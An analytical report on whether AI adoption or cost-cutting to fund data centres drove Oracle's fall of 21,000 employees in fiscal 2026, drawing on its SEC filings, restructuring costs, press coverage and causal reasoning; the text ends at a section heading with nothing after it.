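# Whether AI or cost-cutting drove Oracle's 21,000 job cuts of fiscal 2026

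## Oracle's job cuts and the June 2026 annual report

Oracle is an American company that sells database software, business applications and cloud computing. On 22 June 2026 it published its annual report for fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. Oracle had about 141,000 employees at the end of that year, 21,000 fewer than a year earlier, and it wrote in the report that adopting artificial intelligence (AI) had led to some of the reductions. It also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres that year, largely to serve customers who build and run AI models. Journalists and analysts have since disagreed about how the job cuts and the AI spending are related.

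### From software licences to data centres

For most of its history, Oracle earned its money mainly from software licences. A bank or hospital would pay to run on its own computers an Oracle database, the program that stores and retrieves its records, plus a yearly fee for support and updates. Oracle sold applications for accounting, payroll and supply chains on the same terms.

Oracle sells two kinds of cloud services, in which it runs the machines and customers subscribe. Cloud applications are finished programs for tasks such as finance and personnel management. They include NetSuite, for smaller companies, and the hospital software Oracle acquired with the health-technology firm Cerner. Cloud infrastructure is computing power, storage and networking that customers rent to run their own programs. It includes the graphics processors on which AI developers train and run their models.

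Infrastructure has grown much faster. Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows that cloud services rose from 37% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026, while infrastructure's share of that cloud revenue rose from 35% to 53%. Multiplying these shares gives infrastructure about 13% of Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2024 and about 27% in fiscal 2026. Total revenue for fiscal 2026 was $67.4 billion (Oracle, 2026). The shift continued in the quarter to 31 August 2026, when 60% of revenue came from the cloud and 29% from software, where sales fell by 3% (Oracle, 2026).

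Oracle has to buy the computers it rents out. Most of its capital expenditure, the cash it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, goes on data centres and their equipment. Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, reported capital expenditure of $55.7 billion for fiscal 2026, more than four-fifths of the year's revenue.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company must cover the shortfall another way, such as by borrowing or selling shares. A smaller payroll increases cash from operations and narrows the shortfall, which is why spending on data centres is relevant to the debate over the layoffs.

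### What Oracle disclosed on 22 June 2026

Companies with shares listed in the United States file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After each of the other three quarters they file a shorter, unaudited report, the Form 10-Q. The 10-K contains audited accounts, a description of the business, and a section of risk factors, where the company warns investors about what could harm it. In one heading of that section, Oracle warns that its "periodic workforce restructurings and reorganizations can be disruptive".

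Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, about 49,000 in the United States and 92,000 abroad. A year earlier it had 162,000, as Moon (2026) noted in *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*. The drop of 21,000 is 13% of the earlier workforce.

The 141,000 figure covers only full-time employees, not contractors. It is the headcount on 31 May, so it still includes anyone who left Oracle in June or later.

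### The sequence of the cuts

Oracle records severance and related costs for these cuts under its 2026 Restructuring Plan. It opened the plan early in the fiscal year and told investors what expenses and savings it expected in the 10-Q for the quarter to 31 August 2025. The first round of layoffs came at about the same time. Stocktwits' *Oracle Quietly Raises Restructuring Fund By $500M* reports that the company laid off more than 3,000 people in August and September 2025.

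By the following March, investors were expecting more job cuts. On 9 March, Fortune (2026) previewed Oracle's quarterly results and put job cuts first among the issues that could move the share price. Oracle released the results the next day and announced that it had been reorganising its product developers into smaller groups because AI could now write code efficiently. On 11 March, it raised the expected cost of the restructuring plan by $500 million.

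Oracle sent the dismissal emails on 31 March 2026. They went to staff in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay, according to *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы. In the emails, Oracle attributed the decision to its current business needs and a broader organisational change, an explanation general enough to fit almost any cause.

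Oracle closed its fiscal year on 31 May and filed the 10-K on 22 June. Further cuts were already under way. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Oracle cut around 500 jobs in June in Romania, where it employs about 4,000 people, after cutting roughly 400 there in late 2025. News of a larger round emerged in August. Managers had to pick the people to dismiss before 1 September, and some teams faced reductions of 10% or more, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Planning Fresh Round Of Layoffs To Offset AI Infrastructure Costs*.

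That round began on Monday 14 September 2026. *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Business Insider account based on interviews with three of the people dismissed and a copy of the email, which read "today is your last working day". *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) reported cuts in NetSuite, Cerner and the cloud infrastructure division as well, based on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former employees. Oracle did not disclose the size of the round and kept hiring for AI and data-centre jobs, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026).

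The September round falls in fiscal 2027, so it is not part of the 21,000. Some press accounts make this unclear by placing the 21,000 in "this fiscal year". Oracle's next results, for the quarter ending 30 November, are due in December 2026.

### Why 21,000 is not a count of layoffs

Several headlines in June had Oracle laying off 21,000 people, Moon's among them. The number is a net headcount change, the difference between two year-end totals, and layoffs are only one of the things that move it:

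net fall = layoffs + resignations, retirements and other departures − new hires

Oracle published the two headcount totals. The workforce section of the 10-K breaks down employees by line of business and gives their average length of service (about eight years), but not the number of layoffs, resignations or hires. Because only the net change in headcount is known, the number of layoffs could be well below or well above 21,000.

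Press estimates in March 2026 ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 job cuts, and they warrant caution, especially the upper figure. SentiSense's *Oracle Raises Restructuring Budget to $2.1B as AI Reshapes Workforce*, a machine-written market summary, attributed the 30,000 figure to unnamed analysts and noted that Oracle had confirmed no target. The figure was also a forecast of how many people the reorganisation could affect, so later stories that repeat it as a count overstate it.

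The equation shows how much hiring each end of the range would require. If Oracle laid off 10,000 people over the fiscal year, the number who left by other routes must have exceeded the number hired by 11,000. That is easy to believe in a workforce of 162,000. If 8% of staff, about 13,000 people, resigned or retired, Oracle would have hired only 2,000. If it laid off 30,000, it must have hired 9,000 more people than left voluntarily. With the same 8% leaving, that means about 22,000 hires in a year of repeated cuts. The 8% is only an illustration, since Oracle's resignation rate is not public. But the upper end would require much more hiring than one would expect from a company in this position, even one recruiting for its data centres.

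Oracle may have announced more layoffs during fiscal 2026 than the 21,000 figure includes. In the European Union, collective redundancies take effect no earlier than 30 days after the employer notifies the authorities, as Stanciuc explained in the article on the $700 million, and member states may extend the period to 60 days. An employee who learned of a redundancy in the spring could therefore still have been on the payroll on 31 May.

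Layoff notices filed under the U.S. Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act are another partial source. The Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and state agencies publish the notices. Each notice is good evidence for the site it covers because the employer files it and states how many jobs are affected. But the requirement generally applies only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so small cuts spread over many offices can go unreported. The Act also doesn't cover the roughly 65% of Oracle's staff who work outside the United States. Adding up Oracle's notices therefore gives only a minimum for U.S. job cuts, and a low total is not evidence that the worldwide cuts were small.

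Little is therefore known about gross layoffs. Oracle laid off more than 3,000 people in the first round and an unknown but probably larger number in the second. The best reason to think the second round was larger is how much Oracle paid for it.

### The cost of the plan

Oracle has twice raised its estimate of the plan's total cost, most of which is severance. It records the actual expense in stages, as it commits to particular cuts. The total is a forecast, though some reports misleadingly describe it as a reserve or as money set aside.

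| Date of estimate | Expected total cost | Expense recorded so far | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | up to $1.6 billion | $826 million | Fortune |
| March 2026 | $2.1 billion | $982 million | Stocktwits (total), CRN (expense) |
| September 2026 | about $2.8 billion | about $2.1 billion | Stanciuc |

The September figures come from a Bloomberg report on Oracle's quarterly filing, as relayed by Stanciuc. In that filing Oracle tied the extra $700 million to "additional actions that we expect to take". The disclosure came on Friday 11 September, and the emails went out the following Monday. In March, Oracle had also raised its estimate first, on the 11th, and sent the emails on the 31st. Both times, the higher estimate was an early public sign of a round of cuts that Oracle had not yet announced.

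Restructuring expense within fiscal 2026 also follows the layoffs fairly closely. Oracle (2025) recorded $402 million in the quarter to 31 August 2025, against $73 million in the same quarter of 2024. Subtracting the $402 million from Fortune's running total leaves about $424 million for the autumn quarter, which included the September 2025 layoffs. The expense then fell to $156 million in the quarter to 28 February, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*.

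Restructuring and other expenses came to $1.84 billion for the full year. They were $374 million the year before, according to TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce*, so they rose almost fivefold. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves roughly $860 million for the fourth, when the 31 March emails were sent. That is nearly half the year's total and about twice the expense in either quarter of the first round.

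The $1.84 billion expense does not reveal the number of layoffs. It averages $184,000 each for 10,000 people and about $61,000 each for 30,000. Either average is conceivable, because severance varies so much with country, salary and length of service, and an unknown part of the total is not severance. The accounts do show that Oracle spent far more on job cuts than on its routine cuts of the year before. Resignations that it left unfilled would have cost it almost nothing, so they cannot explain the whole fall in headcount. If layoffs were at the low end of the press estimates, though, resignations and other voluntary departures could still explain about half of the fall.

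In June, Stan wrote in The Next Web that Oracle itself had attributed the job losses to AI adoption, which would mean the company needs fewer people because AI now does part of their work. In September, Stanciuc wrote in the same publication that Oracle had cut the 21,000 jobs to pay for data centres. On that account, Oracle was spending the savings on AI, whether or not AI could do any of the lost jobs.

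## What it can mean to say that AI caused a layoff

Both of those accounts blame AI, one for doing people's work and the other for its cost. In April, Curry (2026) asked in *Is AI Driving Tech Layoffs or Masking Deeper Cuts?* whether AI was replacing workers or giving companies an excuse for cost cuts they had long planned. Much of the press has framed the question the same way. This framing leaves out some possibilities and treats others as opposites when they can be true together.

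### Five claims

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce. The firm's Andy Challenger attributed November's rise in cuts partly to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI" (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). That phrase could cover any of the claims below.

The most literal meaning is substitution: a company cuts a job because AI now does its tasks, or lets fewer people do them. If ten programmers with a coding tool can do what twelve did before, the company can cut two jobs, even though AI does nobody's whole job. Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in its *Challenger Report March 2026* that actual replacement was visible in technology companies, where AI can take over coding. AI may also replace jobs in customer support. Sanz's blog post *The AI Layoff Taxonomy* gives the example of the software company Salesforce, which shrank its support staff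 from 9,000 to 5,000 while an AI agent answered customers' questions.

In an anticipatory cut, managers eliminate jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that when headlines attribute layoffs to AI, the companies have often written only that they expect AI to cover the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, found that such cuts were common. Of the 1,006 executives they surveyed, 39% reported low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% reported large ones, according to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*. Another 29% were hiring fewer people for the same reason. These figures rely on executives' own accounts of their reasons.

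A funding cut is a layoff that frees money for other spending, which in Oracle's case is AI data centres. Challenger said in a statement carried by CBS News that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, says in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that some of the US public companies in his research laid people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital.

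A company may also shift staff towards AI products, cutting jobs on older products and hiring people to build and sell the new ones. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes a version of this in which firms cut roles that AI can automate while recruiting for new AI-related roles. But a shift doesn't require automation. A company might close the team that maintains an old payroll program because it would rather pay people to sell computing power to AI developers. It then spends the savings on other employees, whereas a company that cuts jobs to fund AI infrastructure spends them on buildings and machines.

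The remaining claim is that the cuts were ordinary restructuring, made for reasons unrelated to AI. A merger may have left two people doing one job, a product may have lost its customers, or the company may have hired too many people a few years earlier. When a company presents such cuts as the result of AI, critics call it AI washing.

### AI washing

The term "AI washing" originally referred to products. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting the AI in a product, service or process, and compares it to greenwashing, or making misleading environmental claims. For example, a company might relabel a rule-based workflow as "AI-powered". More recently, people have begun to use the term for companies that blame AI for job cuts, as Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* explains. Bose (2026),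 in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, gives "redundancy washing" as another name for this, which avoids confusion with the original meaning.

An engineer with access to a product can check what its AI does. Checking why a company cut a job requires different evidence, about what its managers considered and what they would have done otherwise. A company whose AI works well can still use it as an excuse for layoffs.

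Several people in the industry think this is common. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that employ too many people, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also accused companies of AI washing, as Curry reports. One motive is to avoid embarrassment. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing*, citing the New York Times, says that blaming AI may cause less controversy than admitting to bad planning. Another motive is to raise the share price, since investors may read an AI layoff as a sign of foresight. Managers may still expect this reward, but the evidence for it is weak. Ma and his colleagues reported in Fortune that share prices on average barely moved when companies announced such layoffs.

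Fortune (2026) noted in August that some companies instead avoid mentioning AI because they fear a public outcry. So the fact that Oracle's dismissal emails don't mention AI is not evidence that AI played no part. Statistics on AI layoffs have the same weakness. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's firm records the reasons employers give and does not measure causes.

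Writers also disagree about what counts as AI washing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) applies the term when the actual reasons for cuts are financial, such as cost-cutting, overhiring during the pandemic or poor performance. The research firm Forrester, quoted by Built In, applies it to companies that attribute "financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Forrester's wording could cover many anticipatory cuts. But managers who sincerely expect AI to take over a job are at worst mistaken, so it seems better to keep the term for cuts that had another reason. Cuts made to fund AI are a borderline case. A company that gives this as its reason is telling the truth, but if it says that AI made the jobs unnecessary, it is AI washing.

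### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test involves imagining that one suspected cause was absent, with everything else unchanged, and judging whether the result would still have happened. The two main questions for Oracle are whether a job would still have been cut if the AI tools had not existed, and whether it would have been cut if Oracle had not needed money for data centres.

In a pure case of substitution, the job would have survived without the AI tools, but would have been cut even if the data centres had cost nothing. In a funding cut, the job would have survived if the data centres had cost nothing, but would have been cut even without the tools. Neither change would have prevented an ordinary restructuring cut.

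Each of the other two claims needs its own question. An anticipatory cut looks like substitution at first, because without any AI tools managers would have had nothing to anticipate. The way to distinguish them is to ask whether managers would still have cut the job if they had considered only what the tools could already do. For a shift of staff, the question is whether the company would still have cut the job if it had no AI products to staff.

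Asking what would have happened "without AI" can't separate substitution from funding cuts, because removing AI removes both. If nobody had invented modern AI, Oracle's programmers would have no AI coding tools, and Oracle would have no AI developers renting its data centres. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the causes of disease. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) cites the argument that a causal effect is not well defined until one specifies how the cause would be removed.

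A layoff can often be due to both AI and cost-cutting. Substitution cuts costs by replacing a salary with a cheaper AI tool. A funding cut, made to help pay for AI spending, is also cost-cutting caused by AI, even though no AI does the work. After the March layoffs, the analyst firm Constellation Research wrote that it remained to be seen whether AI had made Oracle more efficient or the company had to cut costs any way it could. Both could be true, and a shortage of cash may even have led managers to look for work that AI could take over.

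### A worked example of overlapping causes

In an invented example, AI tools make 15 of a team's 100 jobs unnecessary, and the manager would cut those 15 even with no pressure on the budget. Separately, head office needs money for data centres and demands 20 cuts. The manager cuts the 15 jobs and five more. Without the tools, she would have cut the same 20.

| | Head office demands 20 cuts | No budget target |
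|---|---|---|
| AI tools available | 20 jobs go | 15 jobs go |
| No AI tools | 20 jobs go | No jobs go |

Five of the cuts depend on the budget target alone. For the other 15, either cause would have been enough. The philosopher David Lewis called such causes redundant. In his definition, quoted in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010), both events happen, either one alone would have produced the result, and with neither there would have been no result.

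The simple counterfactual test is misleading when either of two causes would have been enough to eliminate the same jobs. All 20 jobs would still have been cut without the tools, so the tools appear to account for none of the cuts. Only 15 would have been cut without the target, so the target appears to account for five, or 25%. Together, the two causes appear to account for only 25% of the cuts, even though no jobs would have been cut if both had been absent.

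We can also count the cuts that each cause was sufficient to produce. The tools were sufficient for 15 cuts (75%) and the target for 20 (100%). These add up to 175% because the 15 overlapping cuts are counted twice. Both sums are correct, but they answer different questions. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) associates the counterfactual approach with the question "what if?" and the sufficient-cause approach with "why does it happen?"

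Timing matters too. Suppose the manager cut the 15 jobs in March because of the tools, but head office would have forced her to cut them in September anyway. Gatto and Campbell count something as a cause if the result would not have happened when it did without it. By that standard the tools caused the 15 layoffs, but a comparison of year-end headcount would not show this because the total would be the same with or without the tools.

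Without the tools, she might not have chosen the same 20 people. If she would have cut a fifth of every group, 3 of the 15 jobs that the tools cover would have gone, along with 17 others. The tools still don't change the number of cuts, but because of them 12 people lost their jobs in place of 12 colleagues. A company-wide figure like Oracle's 21,000 cannot show this effect.

Sometimes a cut needs both causes. Suppose that without a budget target the manager would have found other work for the 15, and that without the tools she would have persuaded head office that the team could not spare them. Removing either cause would have saved all 15 jobs, so each accounts for 100% of the cuts and the shares sum to 200%. Levine notes that when researchers take causes one at a time, the shares usually add up to more than 100%, and that crediting a case to one cause over another is often arbitrary. A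 statement such as "AI caused 60% of the layoffs" therefore means little until the speaker explains what would have happened without AI.

### What each claim predicts

Nobody can test the five claims by rerunning Oracle's fiscal year without coding tools or without data centres. But the claims have different implications, some of which outsiders can observe.

| Claim | Which jobs go | When they go | Output afterwards | Rehiring |
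|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Jobs with many tasks that the tools already do | After staff have started using the tools | The team does as much as before with fewer people | Little for the same work |
| Anticipatory cut | Jobs that managers expect AI to take over | Before the tools can do the work | Falls, or backlogs grow, unless the tools improve in time | Likely if the forecast was wrong |
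| Funding cut | Jobs that save a lot of money and do little immediate harm to sales, whether or not AI can do them | When investment or debt puts pressure on cash | Falls in the affected teams, unless they had people to spare | Possible once cash recovers |
| Shift towards AI products | Jobs on older products | Around the time the company hires for AI products | Falls for older products and rises for AI products | Mostly of people with different skills |
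| Ordinary restructuring | Duplicate jobs, jobs on declining products, jobs in teams that grew too fast | After a merger, a fall in sales or a hiring spree | Changes little if the jobs were surplus | Little, unless the company moves the work elsewhere |

Job titles alone will rarely show whether AI caused a layoff. Programmers do work that AI tools can do, but they are also expensive, so cuts among them fit both substitution and a funding cut. There is stronger evidence of substitution if a company names the tasks that AI has taken over and the number of people doing them falls correspondingly. Cuts to jobs that AI cannot do are evidence against substitution, at least for those jobs.

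Output is a better test, but only if it is measured for the team that lost people. Oracle's revenue per employee would probably have risen under any of the five claims, because the company was renting out far more computing power and employing fewer people. Angelo (2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had cut staff, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. This gives some reason to think that many of the cuts were not successful substitution, though it can't show what happened at any one company.

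Managers have also expected AI to reduce headcount at more organisations than it has. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% in 2026 said it had. A premature cut can still turn out to be right if the tools improve quickly enough, so the date of a cut matters as much as what AI can do now.

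Rehiring for the same work is a sign that the tools could not replace the people. The workforce-planning company Orgvue found that 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in the hope of AI savings later had to rehire, according to HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. The absence of rehiring is weaker evidence that the tools could replace them, because a company may have decided to do without the work or moved it abroad. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reported in November that the Australian airline Qantas had announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul that also sends some corporate functions overseas. A search for rehiring only in Australia would miss the people overseas who now do that work. A search for Oracle's replacements would likewise have to cover its contractors and its offices outside the United States.

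## What Oracle's filings say about the cause

Oracle's managers know why they cut jobs, and the company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about the reasons. Oracle discusses those reasons in three parts of its June 2026 10-K: the risk factor on workforce restructurings, the management discussion (in which executives explain the year's results), and Note 7 to the accounts, which covers restructuring costs. It mentions AI as a reason in the risk factor and Note 7, but gives no number or share for AI or any other cause.

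### The sentence about AI

In the risk factor, Oracle says it has a restructuring plan and will keep adjusting its workforce under it. The reasons it gives are management changes, product changes, performance issues, changes in strategy, acquisitions, and other internal or external considerations. Most of these are reasons for ordinary restructuring, though a change in strategy could also mean a shift towards AI products.

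In the next sentence, which begins "In addition", Oracle names a further cause, "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations". It says this has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

Oracle claims here that its own use of AI caused some of the reductions. That claim does not naturally cover cuts made to help pay for data centres.

The wording is otherwise vague. The sentence gives no dates, and Oracle doesn't connect it to the fall of 21,000 in its headcount. Nor does Oracle explain how AI led to the reductions, so they could include cuts made because AI had taken over the work or cuts made in expectation that it would. "Reductions" can also include jobs left unfilled after people leave. If five people resign from a support team and an AI agent handles their share of the questions, AI has reduced the workforce without layoffs.

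Oracle also warns that restructurings can lower productivity, damage morale and cause the company to lose valuable knowledge, and that they may not produce the expected savings. In the next risk factor, it says that AI tools may require new skills and that it may fail to retrain its staff. It also says in a passage on its AI products that its AI investments include headcount. Oracle therefore links AI to both hiring and job cuts, but does not quantify either.

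### What Oracle says the plan was for

In the management discussion, Oracle instead emphasizes its cloud business, writing that most of the initiatives in the 2026 Restructuring Plan served "our continued emphasis in developing, marketing, selling and delivering our cloud-based offerings". This is consistent with Oracle shifting staff from older products to newer ones, including the infrastructure that AI developers rent. Oracle doesn't mention its own use of AI in this passage.

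Oracle is counting initiatives rather than jobs, so we can't conclude that AI tools account for less than half of the cuts. A plan could contain six small reorganisations of cloud teams and one large cut in finance. Most of its initiatives would then serve the cloud business, even if most of the lost jobs were in finance. The causes can also overlap, since a cloud team might shrink because its programmers use AI.

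Oracle adds that investments in its cloud offerings, including cloud infrastructure, offset some of the plan's savings. This is the closest it comes, in writing about the restructuring, to saying that job cuts helped pay for data centres. But this describes where money went, and Oracle could have cut the jobs for other reasons and then spent the savings on the cloud. The investments are in "resources and geographies", which could include new staff in other countries as well as equipment.

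In a risk factor on data centres, Oracle warns that the cash it needs for them could force it to "reduce, delay or reprioritize other investments". The passage doesn't mention employees, so it shows that Oracle saw it might have to limit other spending, but not that it cut jobs in response.

Oracle describes AI as part of the restructuring plan in only one of its three passages on restructuring, Note 7. Oracle writes there that management wanted to carry out "certain strategic measures" and make operations more efficient, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". In the risk factor, the words "In addition" separate AI from the reasons for changes made under the plan. Note 7 is therefore better evidence that AI played a part in the layoffs for which Oracle paid severance.

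The note is still limited evidence. The word "including" makes AI one of several means, and Oracle doesn't name the "certain functions". The note also describes what management intended. Executives can approve a plan to save money through AI before the tools have saved any, so the note is consistent with cuts made in anticipation of AI as well as cuts made because AI had already replaced the work.

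### When AI entered the explanation

Oracle did not describe the plan this way at first. The table compares the reasons it has given in its restructuring notes. The September 2026 entry relies on a Chinese-language summary from the financial news site 金融界, *一边加码AI投入一边努力控费！甲骨文(ORCL.US)2026财年重组成本再增7亿美元* (2026).

| Plan | Filing | Oracle's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 plan | June 2026 10-K | Efficiencies "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities" |
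| 2026 plan | September 2025 10-Q | The same words |
| 2026 plan | June 2026 10-K | "Certain strategic measures" and efficiencies, including through AI |
| 2026 plan | September 2026 10-Q | Costs that partly relate to introducing AI in some functions, as summarised by 金融界 |

Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025) explained the company's new plan with the same phrase used for the old one, as the first two rows show. The phrase doesn't mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI played no part in the first round of layoffs, in August and September 2025, because Oracle may have reused standard text. The later change in wording is more informative, because somebody had to decide that the standard text no longer fitted.

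Oracle also stopped giving acquisitions as a reason for the 2026 plan when it rewrote the note. In the management discussion, Oracle wrote in September 2025 that its restructuring plans often accompanied "our acquisition integration strategies", but it had dropped those words by June 2026. Acquisitions remain in the risk factor's general list.

The passage about cloud-based offerings, however, is identical in the two filings, including the part about savings. So in September 2025 Oracle was already describing savings "realized" under a plan that was at most three months old and on which it had paid out only $62 million. Oracle probably didn't write that passage specifically for this plan, so it deserves less weight than the note, which Oracle revised during the year.

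These filings show that Oracle added the words about AI between September 2025 and June 2026, most likely in March 2026. Oracle writes in Note 7 that management "further supplemented" the plan during the fiscal year. Its estimate of the plan's cost was unchanged in December but rose in March, a day after the company said that AI-written code let it use smaller development teams. But Oracle could have added the words in its December filing, or not until June.

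The risk factors are less useful for dating the change, because a company has to report only material changes to them in a 10-Q. In September 2025, Oracle referred investors to the risk factors in its fiscal 2025 annual report and added no warning about AI and jobs.

Oracle's September 2026 filing probably adds little to what the company had disclosed in June about the cause. In June, Oracle wrote only that AI would contribute to efficiencies. In 金融界's summary of the September filing, part of the plan's cost relates to introducing AI. That would be a stronger admission, because it would mean that some of the severance was due to AI. But the two versions are so similar that the summary is probably a loose rendering of the June sentence, which Oracle would have carried forward with a higher cost estimate.

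### The legal weight of a risk factor

The SEC requires companies to include risk factors in the 10-K, and companies also have their own reason to list many of them. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is generally not liable to shareholders for a wrong forecast if it identified the forecast as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Many of those warnings appear in the risk factors.

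A company may lose this protection if it leaves out a risk, and including a minor one does it little harm. So Oracle's mention of AI-related job cuts among its risk factors is weak evidence of how important they were.

The protection covers only forward-looking statements, which Oracle's 10-K defines as all those "other than statements of historical fact". The 10-K gives "may" as an example of a word that marks them. The sentence about AI forecasts that AI "may continue" to reduce Oracle's workforce, but it also states as historical fact that AI has already done so, and Oracle could be liable if that were false.

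The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact, which are facts a reasonable investor would consider important. Shareholders who sue under it must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. Oracle's chief executives and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, the 10-K contains no untrue statement of a material fact.

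In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for making false claims about how they used AI in their services. It brought those cases under a separate law for investment advisers. A case about the reasons for layoffs would be harder to bring, because the SEC would need evidence of what managers were thinking.

These liability risks make it unlikely that Oracle invented a link between AI and its job cuts, so we have good reason to believe that AI led to some of the cuts. But the risks give us almost no information about how many, because the sentence would be true even if AI had led to only a few dozen job cuts. Oracle could have published the same words whether AI accounted for 1% of the reductions or 80%.

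Legal caution could also explain why Oracle wrote that AI has "resulted" in cuts. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, the company knew this had already happened. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question, which left the ruling in place. Since then, a careful lawyer who knew of even a few AI-related cuts would have had reason to avoid describing them as only a possibility.

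Note 7 is somewhat stronger evidence. US accounting rules require a company to describe the facts and circumstances that led to a restructuring, so Oracle had to give an explanation there. Oracle's auditor also examined the note as part of the accounts. But the auditor mainly checks whether Oracle recorded the right costs in the right period, and would not normally work out how many jobs Oracle would have kept without AI.

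Neither SEC rules nor accounting rules require a company to break down its job cuts by cause, so the lack of a figure for AI-related cuts is not evidence that Oracle was hiding a large number or that the number was small.

### Were Oracle's lawyers comfortable with the claim?

Stan's account in The Next Web suggests that Oracle's lawyers were comfortable telling regulators that AI replaces jobs. The suggestion has some merit. Lawyers review a 10-K closely, and Oracle's lawyers accepted a sentence that links AI to a smaller workforce. If they had thought the link was false, they would have had good reason to remove it.

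But they accepted a narrower claim than "AI replaces jobs". Oracle wrote that adopting AI had led to reductions, which could be true even if the tools could not yet do the work of the people who left. "Comfortable" is also doubtful, because the sentence could as easily reflect caution as confidence. Lawyers use risk factors to disclose things that shareholders might later accuse the company of concealing, and leaving AI out of a warning about workforce cuts would have been awkward three months after Oracle's March statement about AI-written code.

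The reference to regulators can also mislead, because Oracle writes the 10-K for investors. The SEC may review it and ask questions, but it does not approve a company's explanation for its layoffs.

### How the press reported it

Some of the June coverage was worded more weakly than Oracle's filing, and some made claims that went well beyond it. RTTNews' *Oracle Cuts About 21,000 Jobs In FY26 Amid Increasing AI Adoption* was the most cautious. "Amid" means only that the cuts and AI adoption happened together, whereas Oracle claimed that AI adoption had led to some of the cuts. Reuters' "partly driven" is closest to the filing, because it presents AI as a cause without implying that it was the only one or the largest.

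TechSpot's headline said that Oracle "admits" AI is reducing its workforce. Oracle's filing supports that claim, although "admits" makes a routine disclosure sound like a confession. The headline also mentions the 21,000 job cuts alongside the claim, so readers may easily assume that AI caused all of them.

The Next Web made that connection more directly. Its headline was "SEC filing blames AI", and its summary described AI adoption as "the cause of job losses". Stan was right that Oracle mentioned AI explicitly, but "a cause" would have been more accurate than "the cause", because Oracle gives other reasons in the same paragraph and emphasizes cloud products in the management discussion.

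The technology site Tom's Hardware made the strongest claim, reporting that AI had "directly replaced numerous roles". Oracle did not say that AI now does the work of the people who left, or that it had affected a large number of jobs. Both could be true, but confirming them would require knowing which tasks AI has taken over and how many people used to do them.

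## Which jobs were lost, and the case for ordinary restructuring

Oracle publishes its headcount each year by function and by location, split between the United States and other countries. Comparing the last two years shows which kinds of jobs were lost, which any explanation of the cuts has to account for.

### Headcount by function and country

The table's May 2025 figures come from Oracle's fiscal 2025 10-K, and its May 2026 figures come from the fiscal 2026 10-K. All counts are in thousands.

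| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50 | 43 | −7 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31 | 25 | −6 | −19% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29 | 26 | −3 | −10% |
| Services | 37 | 34 | −3 | −8% |
| General and administrative | 12 | 11 | −1 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3 | 2 | −1 | −33% |
| **All employees** | **162** | **141** | **−21** | **−13%** |
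| United States | 58 | 49 | −9 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104 | 92 | −12 | −12% |

The "services" row is mainly consultants who install and adapt Oracle's products for customers. The cloud and software row covers the people who run the cloud and support customers' software. Oracle relabeled that row in 2026, so it may also have moved some staff between rows.

Oracle appears to round each count to the nearest thousand, which makes the small rows unreliable. Hardware could have lost almost nobody or more than half its staff. The larger rows are more reliable. Sales lost between 16% and 22% of its staff and research and development between 12% and 16%, so sales lost the larger share. Research and development probably lost more people, but the ranges overlap (6,000 to 8,000, against 5,000 to 7,000 in sales).

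### Which explanation the pattern fits

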